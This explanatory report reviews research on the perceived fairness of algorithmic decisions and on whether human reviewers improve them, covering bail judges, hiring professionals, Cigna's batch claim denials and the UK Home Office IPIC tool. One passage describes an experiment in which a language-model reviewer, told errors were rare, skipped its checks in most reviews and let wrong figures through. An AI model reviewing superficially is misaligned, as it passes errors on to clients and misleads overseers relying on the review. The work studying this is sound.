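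### A day in robot court

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two vignette experiments. The first, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants who matched the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories in which a man called John Smith lost his case. In one, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he was in custody for possessing four pounds of marijuana, and the court denied him bail. In the third, he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her.

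Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and participants read that both were very accurate. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. In a hearing with the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered and how changing one would have affected the result. Participants learned that this was possible, but did not see the flowchart or read why John had lost.

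The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants, enough to test whether a hearing raises perceived fairness more for a human judge than for a machine. Participants in both experiments rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

| Change in the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
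| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

All these effects are statistically significant. In the first experiment, the gap between human and machine was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. The gap may grow with the stakes, but the differences between these three figures could easily be due to chance.

### Offsetting the gap

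Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia propose what they call *algorithmic offsetting*: making up for people's lower opinion of a machine by giving its procedure features that the human procedure lacks. In the second experiment, the average effects of a hearing and an interpretable decision add up to almost exactly the size of the gap:

−0.58 (algorithm) + 0.29 (hearing) + 0.30 (interpretable) ≈ 0

The direct comparison is consistent with this sum. Participants rated an algorithm with a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human judge with neither. With about 630 participants per version, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points, so a small difference in either direction is still possible.

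The comparison has some basis in practice, because many human decisions come without a hearing and are hard to follow. If machines can hold hearings more cheaply than officials can, the realistic choice may be between a machine hearing for everyone and a human decision with no hearing. The researchers borrow a standard from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who asks only whether AI judges are at least as fair as human ones.

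However, offsetting people's preference for a human does not remove it. When neither judge held a hearing, the machine scored 0.52 points below the human, and when both did, it scored 0.65 points below. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. There is also no sign that it shrank when both judges' decisions were interpretable. Participants therefore preferred the human judge for some reason other than expecting a hearing or a decision they could follow.

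To find that reason, the researchers asked participants what they believed about the decision-maker and ran a mediation analysis. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, and beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all relevant facts accounted for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John could voice his arguments for only 2 percent. That leaves 29 percent of the gap unexplained, or more if these shares overlap. The rest could reflect a preference for a human as such, or beliefs that the researchers did not ask about, such as who would answer for a mistake.

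Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia infer that the gap could disappear as algorithms prove more accurate. The evidence for this is limited, because they measured beliefs about accuracy without varying them, and in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment such beliefs explained only part of the differences in fairness between the procedures. Telling people that an algorithm is accurate also seems to have limited effect, since participants had read that the algorithm was very accurate and still expected more errors from it than from the judge.

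### Which reasons narrow the gap

Reasons had a larger effect than hearings when participants could read the reasons. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024; revised version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2026), Henning and Langenbach showed official letters to 4,250 people in Germany with a representative mix of ages, genders and education. Each participant read letters about three refusals: an asylum seeker in Cologne was refused a move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived; a mother was refused a bilingual daycare place near her home; and a graduate was refused entry to a master's programme in psychology.

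Some participants read letters signed by an official named Meyer. Others read that the decision was completely automatic, in a letter that was valid without a signature. The letters also differed in the reasons they contained, as in these versions for the asylum seeker:

- No reasons: the authority has rejected the application.
- Token reason: the rejection is based on the current regulations.
- Abstract rule: a move is possible only to join a spouse or minor child, or for something equally important, such as medical treatment or a permanent job.
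- Causal reason: the rule, followed by the explanation that no such relative lives in Hamburg and that no other important reason is apparent.
- Counterfactual reason: the rule, followed by the statement that the authority would have agreed if his wife or minor child had lived there instead of his sister.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the person. The researchers averaged the two ratings, which were closely correlated, into an index that covers both the outcome and the procedure. The causal and counterfactual versions did not differ significantly overall, so the table combines them as "individual reasons".

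| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Token reason | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| Abstract rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Individual reason | 4.01 | 3.82 | 0.19 |

Every kind of reason raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but only individual reasons clearly narrowed the gap between them. Individual reasons raised the rating of automated decisions by about 1.2 points and that of human decisions by 0.8. An automated decision with an individual reason scored 0.6 points higher than a human decision without any reasons.

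Unlike the hearing in the court experiments, individual reasons reduced people's preference for a human even when both letters contained the same reasons. One explanation is that people assume an official looked at the case and had a reason for the decision, even if the letter does not give one. They may not assume this of a machine, so a stated reason tells them more in a machine's letter. This would also explain why the abstract rule, which does not show how it was applied, did less to narrow the gap.

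The gap narrowed unevenly across the three settings. With individual reasons, it fell to less than 0.1 points for university admission. For daycare it remained significant, at 0.26 points with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one. For the asylum seeker it was about 0.2 points and no longer significant, but the margin of error was about 0.25 points, so a gap of 0.4 is still possible.

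A counterfactual reason can also sound like blame. The mother read that she could have received an offer if she had considered daycare centres further away. Participants rated this version less fair than the causal reason, which was that the centres she had chosen were full. They may have felt that the authority was criticising her for wanting a place within walking distance.

The three cases were simple, each with a clear rule and one decisive fact. A complex machine-learning model may not provide a causal reason, because it works with correlations. Henning and Langenbach note that counterfactual reasons are a practical alternative, but that there are often several for the same decision and somebody has to choose among them. They also point out that some legal systems exempt automated decisions from the duty to give reasons, as German administrative law does. In their experiment, automated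 decisions gained the most from individual reasons.

### How this compares with adding a reviewer

The best comparisons are between effects measured in the same experiment. In the German letters, having a human decide raised ratings by 0.56 points when the letter gave no reasons, and adding an individual reason to the automated decision raised them about twice as much. In the second court experiment, a hearing raised ratings about half as much as a human judge did. These humans decided alone, though, rather than reviewing an algorithm's output. In the later court experiments by Chen and colleagues, a judge who barely checked an algorithm's recommendation also closed the gap between algorithmic and human decisions, so a reviewer may sometimes raise ratings as much as a human decision-maker does.

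Experiments that used seven-point scales can be compared more roughly. Each effect below is the difference between a machine procedure with the added feature and the same procedure without it, as a percentage of the scale's length.

| Added to a machine's decision | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Bail | +4 |
| Interpretable decision | Bail | +4 |
| Token reason | Letters from German authorities | +5 |
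| Individual reason | Letters from German authorities | +19 |
| Official who analyses only some cases | Policing, schools and refugees | +3 |
| Official who analyses every case | Policing, schools and refugees | +9 |
| Civil servant who evaluates the output and decides | Holiday rentals | +21 |
| Staff who consider each case | Worker qualification | +1.5 (not significant) |

The ranges overlap, so the table does not show whether reasons or reviewers are generally better. The scales also measured different things. The German participants knew that the authority had refused the request, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged procedures without knowing any outcome. This difference could favour reasons, because people who lose tend to demand a justification more than people who win.

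Two studies compared explanations and human involvement directly, with conflicting results. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a loan experiment in which explanations improved perceived fairness but human oversight had no detectable effect. In Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's hiring experiment, having a human decide mattered more than twice as much to job seekers as a meaningful explanation. The human supervised in the loan experiment but made the decision in the hiring experiment. The job seekers also chose between systems that promised an explanation, without reading one, and a promised explanation may matter less to people than one that tells them what went wrong.

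### Real and token versions

The token reason in the German letters is close to a nominal review, since it shows that the authority met a requirement but gives no information about the case. It still raised the rating of automated decisions by 0.28 points, about a quarter of the gain from an individual reason. It raised the rating of human decisions by 0.41 points, about half of what an individual reason added for those decisions. People were therefore less demanding about reasons when an official had signed the letter.

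University admission was an extreme case. When an official had signed, participants found the token reason as fair as an individual one and fairer than the abstract rule. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the long rule may have overloaded readers. The rule may also have made the refusal look wrong, because it stated a grade limit of 2.10 and the applicant's grade was 1.90, which is better in the German system. Readers could see that she had met the limit, but not that she had too few credit points in biological psychology. A more informative letter can thus seem less fair than an empty one if it leaves readers with an unanswered question.

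Every individual reason in the experiment was true in its story, so the results show that people distinguish a specific reason from an empty one, but not whether they can tell a true reason from an invented one. They would often be unable to, because a program can put someone's details into a plausible sentence whether or not those details determined the result.

The court experiments did not test a token hearing either. Participants in the machine-hearing version read that the algorithm could use the hearing to evaluate John, so they had no reason to think it was a formality. Participants in the no-hearing version read that John had no opportunity to present his case, which may have made that version seem worse than if the text had not mentioned a hearing. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that an institution could hold long hearings that never change an outcome, or give explanations that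 calm people but are untrue.

Older research on hearings with human decision-makers suggests that a hearing with little influence on the decision could make a procedure seem fairer for a while and then backfire. People can find a procedure fairer because they were allowed to speak, even if their views had little influence. But they must feel that somebody listened, and in one study, speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people had little chance of affecting the result. An experiment could test this for machines by giving everyone the same hearing and telling some participants that the algorithm ignores the transcript. If those participants still gave high ratings, machine hearings would carry the same risk of human-washing as a brief human review, even though no human was involved.

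Reasons have a practical advantage over a signature, because the person who receives the letter can check them. The rejected graduate can count her credit points, and if she has ten instead of eight, she knows what to object to. She can't tell from a signature whether the official counted them. But she still needs someone with the authority to change the decision. Reasons also help less when the facts are right but the rule fits the case poorly. An asylum seeker whose sister raised him can learn from the letter that only spouses and minor children count as family, but he can't learn from it whether his case is important enough for an exception.

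## Do human reviewers improve the decisions they review?

Human reviewers often don't improve the decisions they review. When an algorithm is more accurate than the person checking it, that person's changes tend to add more mistakes than they remove. But reviewers differ a great deal, and some improve on the algorithm, mainly by using information it lacked.

### Two ways to get a review wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or change a correct one. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it is wrong, leads to the first mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises older research that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, for example by signing a fraud finding against an honest claimant. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because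 the system did not flag it.

Changing correct outputs can do just as much damage. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

c · e > w · (1 − e)

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of these mistakes removes 40 errors. If the same reviewer also changes 5 percent of the 900 correct outputs, that adds 45 errors, and the decisions end up slightly worse, with 105 errors instead of 100. The override rate would be 8.5 percent, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of diligent review.

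### More acceptance, less accuracy

Sele and Chugunova's experiment is unusual because it measured how the power to intervene affects both people's acceptance of an algorithm and the quality of the decisions. The 292 participants, recruited in Zurich and mostly students, did the forecasting task from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. They predicted high school students' percentiles in mathematics from 20 profiles, each listing nine characteristics such as family background and favourite subject. Before each block of five profiles, participants chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers picked human recommendations that were within 2 percentiles of the model's, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

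For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 could change it as much as they liked. Everyone earned more money for more accurate predictions, but nobody learned during the experiment how well they were doing.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error of the final prediction (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |
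| Confidence in their own predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |

Participants who could adjust the algorithm's recommendations were more willing to use it and more confident in their predictions, but those predictions were less accurate. The loss of accuracy was small, about 3 percent of the average error, and barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), though there was no sign of the improvement people expect from a reviewer.

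Participants changed 63 percent of the recommendations, even though each was already filled in and accepting it took no effort, so rubber-stamping was not the problem. They changed the algorithm's recommendations as often as a person's, though those changes were about 0.9 percentiles smaller. Sele and Chugunova interpret this difference as automation bias. But automation bias in the strict sense requires that people have other information showing the advice is wrong, and these participants had none.

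This lack of information also helps explain the experiment's most worrying result. Participants changed 64 percent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, and they changed the latter by less. Reviewers who are meant to catch serious errors should do the opposite. A large error meant that a student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, and participants could not recognise such students because they saw only the profile. An official who can telephone an applicant has a better chance of recognising such cases.

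Like Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, the experiment is limited as evidence on perceived legitimacy because its participants used the algorithm rather than being subject to its decisions. But when asked how often a human should stay involved when algorithms make important decisions about people, participants gave an average answer of 75 out of 100, and over 30 percent chose 100. They did not know that their own adjustments had, on average, made the predictions worse.

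### Can overseers stop a biased algorithm?

If reviewers correct bias, they should resist a discriminatory algorithm more than a fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 people from the two countries play the part of applicants. Their job was to add up numbers for five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, turned it into 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

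Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Their pay depended on the performance of one of the applicants they chose. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so a professional could see that a man received two plus signs for being a man and a woman received two minus signs for being a woman.

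The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, although the experiment may exaggerate this advantage because the researchers trained the models on the same applicants.

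An algorithm's bias can affect who gets a job or a loan even when its influence is weak and reviewers often disagree with it. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic AI reversed it. The generic AI also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals mostly added their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and such preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The 13 participants who were interviewed saw their value in judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. They had little opportunity to do this in the experiment, because they saw the same six characteristics as the generic AI and could not talk to anyone. They also said they would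 put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. It is therefore doubtful that employees can be relied on to correct a bias that their employer's guidelines favour.

### Judges and risk scores

Court records provide more realistic evidence, because judges review risk scores in real cases with serious consequences. Judges often override the scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and an officer's notes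 on mental illness or threats to a victim.

Judges reviewed cases largely from a file and generally made up their minds before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the judge typically asked no questions.

To test whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. This comparison does not penalise judges for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. The researchers could therefore use the records of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate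 how all defendants below that score would have behaved.

The share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the judges' own release rates. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Sixty-nine percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The results were similar when the researchers counted only rearrests, only violent rearrests or only missed court dates, so the judges were probably not accepting more errors on minor matters to prevent serious crimes.

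In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) seem to have found that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, made better decisions than a risk tool would have made alone. In their randomised trial, the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, and saw the recommendation of the tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge disagreed with the tool in 30 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation and 24 percent when shown it, but seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The tool alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have misbehaved if released, especially non-white arrestees. The results are interim and cover about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

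| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge was harsher than a lenient recommendation | 12% | 11% |
| Judge was more lenient than a harsh recommendation | 54% | 48% |
| All overrides | 18% | 24% |
| Judge compared with the algorithm alone | More misconduct at the same release rate | Less unnecessary cash bail |

Judges in the two places overrode each type of recommendation at similar rates, yet the overrides look harmful in one place and helpful in the other, partly because the studies measured different things. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. If unnecessary bail counts as a mistake, the judge improved on a tool this strict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared only how well the judges and the tool told risky defendants from safe ones. A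 county could fix excessive strictness without a reviewer by changing the tool's threshold, but until it does, the judge's leniency protects people from unnecessary bail.

The override rate does not distinguish good reviewers from bad ones within the same court either. In the mid-Atlantic city, the more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases, but they used the additional information differently. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, whereas the more accurate judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial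 resources. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more accurate group.

### Do judges reduce disparities?

Only about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city produced smaller disparities than the algorithm did between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

Discretion had mixed effects in sentencing too. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a risk assessment tool meant to keep low-risk people out of prison in Virginia. They found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but that this did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Judges' departures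 from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review. Discretion thus seems to have spared some young people longer sentences while adding to a racial disparity.

Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases, perhaps because judges had less to fear from a mistake if the algorithm had recommended it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the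 algorithm more often under public scrutiny did not noticeably improve their decisions.

Overall, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the recommendations' influence declined over time. Automation bias may be less common among judges than among other workers because judges are used to deciding alone and have clear authority to disagree. The same may not be true of a junior official who has to get through hundreds of fraud alerts a day.

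### When the system is better than the reviewer

Whether review is useful depends heavily on the system's accuracy. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than the humans, but where it was not, the combination did better than either alone.

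Outperforming the better of the two alone is a demanding standard for a hybrid of official and algorithm. The hybrid can make fewer mistakes than the official and still make more than the algorithm. In that case, an agency whose officials used to decide alone may gain accuracy by adopting the hybrid, while an agency that already relied on the algorithm loses accuracy by adding an official.

The formula for yes-or-no decisions helps explain why. Suppose the system with 100 errors in 1,000 cases improves until it makes only 20, and the reviewer still corrects 40 percent of wrong outputs and changes 5 percent of correct ones. The review now removes 8 errors and adds 49, raising the total from 20 to 61. To break even at the old error rate, the reviewer had to change wrong outputs 9 times as readily as correct ones; at the new rate, it has to be 49 times. A sensible reviewer would intervene less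 as the system improved, but would then also contribute less. If the system is very accurate, this kind of review may do the least harm when the reviewer changes almost nothing.

This matters more now than when most of these studies began. The risk tools in the court studies add up points for a few facts, such as age and earlier convictions. A current language model can read the officer's notes and the rest of the file, so it may have much of the information that gave the best judges their advantage. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, and found that it was also harsher than the judge. But they gave it only the facts that the risk tool used, and the model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do with a full file.

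There is still little experimental evidence on how well officials check the output of current language models in decisions about people. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this task differs in kind from checking a narrow tool. A narrow tool produces a score, to which the official adds context and judgment, whereas a general-purpose model does the analysis itself. An official can therefore find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or by redoing it, and redoing it would use up the time the model was supposed to save.

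The argument is convincing for some outputs but too sweeping for others. If a model writes that a claimant earned 900 euros in March and cites the payslip, an official can check this in seconds. If it concludes that the claimant's account is not credible, the official has to read the whole file to check that. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that fits this distinction. Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also points out that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

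A reviewer who expects few mistakes also has less reason to look for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model as the reviewer of drafts, 30 percent of which were defective. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the prompt gave a rate of 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of the 40. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of mistakes, so the experiment shows how a reviewer who weighs those costs would act, not how a tired official behaves. Still, it suggests that an agency can weaken its own review by overstating its system's accuracy.

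Some organisations may do better by having software review people's decisions instead of the reverse. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), researchers selecting studies for literature reviews used language models to check human decisions. The models flagged studies that people had wrongly excluded and that the reviews would otherwise have lost. The researchers did not measure how much this improved the overall results. An agency could similarly use software to flag doubtful refusals by officials, who would then reconsider them.

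### When review helped

The best-supported reason for having a reviewer is that the reviewer may have information the algorithm lacks. The most accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than a second algorithm that the researchers had trained to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded data alone, which suggests that the judges drew on something outside those data. Angelova and colleagues also mention a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve diagnoses on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. Extra information is not enough by itself, though, since the less accurate judges had the same reports and used them badly.

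When reviewers see the algorithm's recommendation can also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, shown either before or after they had formed a judgment. Incorrect support affected their judgments. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance. This resembles the high-involvement procedure that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants found fairest, in which the official always makes a separate analysis.

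Warnings about bias have had mixed results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a parole task in which 48 people without professional experience decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity with the chart than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups, and adding the chart improved fairness only marginally compared with the recommendations alone. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the balanced recommendations rather than from people watching for bias. The professionals in Italy and Germany also knew how their AI treated gender, and it still influenced them.

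Reviewers also need to know what the system is meant to achieve. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) consider employment offices where an algorithm recommends who should receive training and a local official decides. If policymakers want to help a disadvantaged group gain qualifications but the official does not know this, the official may give the places to people who are likely to find work soon. Even accurate predictions about each person would then lead to the wrong choices. In their simulations, officials who could change only a limited number of recommendations still significantly affected whether the programme met its goals.

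## How can a real review be told from a rubber stamp?

The most direct test is to give reviewers cases with known errors and count how many they catch. The override rate is easier to get, but it can be the same for a reviewer who catches nearly every error and for one who misses most of them. Working conditions also give clues, since a reviewer who has two seconds per file and no other information can hardly be examining the case.

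### How a review becomes nominal

Even diligent reviewers can end up rubber-stamping decisions. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) calls it quasi-automation when a person formally decides but in practice only confirms a system's output. His seven criteria for recognising it include how much time, information and training the reviewer has, and whether the reviewer has the authority to change the output and regularly does so.

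Time is the most obvious constraint. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, that a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That leaves almost no time to question an algorithm's warning about the traveller. He also reports that Facebook's content moderators typically had only a few seconds for each item, and that another algorithm then checked their answers for consistency.

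More time does little to help a reviewer who sees only the information the algorithm used, such as an official who rechecks a licence in the same outdated database.

Reviewers can also have formal authority that they can't easily use. Wagner describes police officers who search air passengers flagged by an algorithm that uses booking and social media data. In theory, the officers can ignore a recommendation. But the police also use the searches to test whether the algorithm is targeting the right people, so an officer who skips one leaves a gap in the test. Wagner thinks officers are very unlikely to ignore the recommendations, though he bases this partly on conversations with people who know the field, not on search records.

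Reviewers may also assume that somebody else has checked. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes an exercise in which experts played developers, reviewers or decision subjects. Each group thought the others had more information and control, although all had received the same handouts. In a real agency, a reviewer might confirm an odd output because they assume the developers know better, while the developers rely on the reviewer to catch it.

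Software can make agreeing easier than disagreeing. Suppose an official must finish 100 files a day, and agreeing with the software takes one click while disagreeing requires a three-minute explanation. Disagreeing ten times takes half an hour, and the official never has to explain the other 90 decisions. Requiring a reason for every decision would remove this imbalance, but officials might then paste the same sentence into every file. A default alone doesn't always lead to rubber-stamping. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment changed most of the recommendations even though accepting them took no effort, but they had no daily quota or supervisor.

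### Insurance doctors who sign in batches

The health insurer Cigna has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for more than a decade. Its software checks each billed test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna automatically pays claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs, who can sign the denials.

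In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, according to former employees. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

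If these figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 denials. They may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but they could have given five minutes to at most one claim in 250, even if they spent no time on the rest.

Cost helps explain why the review was so brief. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. So Cigna had paid many small claims without checking them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a conventional review would have cost.

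One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor's letter had also referred to van Terheyden's records, so consulting more information did not by itself make the review a good one.

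Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that the denials make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. Cigna also says that the software matches codes and "does not involve algorithms", although matching codes by a fixed rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

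The 94 percent figure covers claims paid without a doctor's involvement, so it doesn't measure how carefully doctors looked at the rest. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

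Even on Cigna's account, the doctors worked largely from information the software had already compared. They could confirm that two codes didn't match, but they couldn't tell from the codes whether the patient's doctor had entered the wrong one or had a good reason for an unusual test. Cigna points out that the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, and that patients can appeal. But according to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in one of its documents that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

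Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, but let the patients pursue claims that it had breached its duties to members of its health plans and violated California's unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026. They planned to file their main arguments for a class action by 29 October, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court has yet to decide whether the doctors' review was genuine. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

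### Immigration staff and hiring managers

The Home Office, the British government's immigration department, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what staff might do next in a case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that a member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it, with no targets for how many to accept. The Home Office therefore says that IPIC does not make automated decisions.

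The campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about the tool in August 2025. The group's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data by IPIC and a second tool. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the tools the UK was trialling or using, and called it opaque.

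Having no targets removes one source of pressure to agree, but staff can still accept nearly every recommendation. Unlike the Cigna records, which describe what doctors reportedly did, the Home Office's explanation covers only what staff are able to do. Outsiders would need figures on time per case, rejections and errors to tell whether IPIC's reviewers examine the cases or merely confirm the recommendations.

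Organisations can also be mistaken about their own reviews. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises an ICO report on automated recruitment tools, which found that most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions but were in practice using them to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. DLA Piper reads the report as a strong signal that the regulator may take action against employers who fall short.

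The ICO also points out that one hiring process can contain both real and nominal review. A manager may weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another with a click because of a low score. The manager can honestly say they read applications with care, even though the rejected candidates, who are the most likely to complain, got no such reading. Auditors therefore have to sample the rejections separately.

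### What an override rate can show

Wagner considers it highly likely that a reviewer lacks real control if their only function is to agree with the machine and very rarely disagree. But this inference can fail, as the arithmetic shows.

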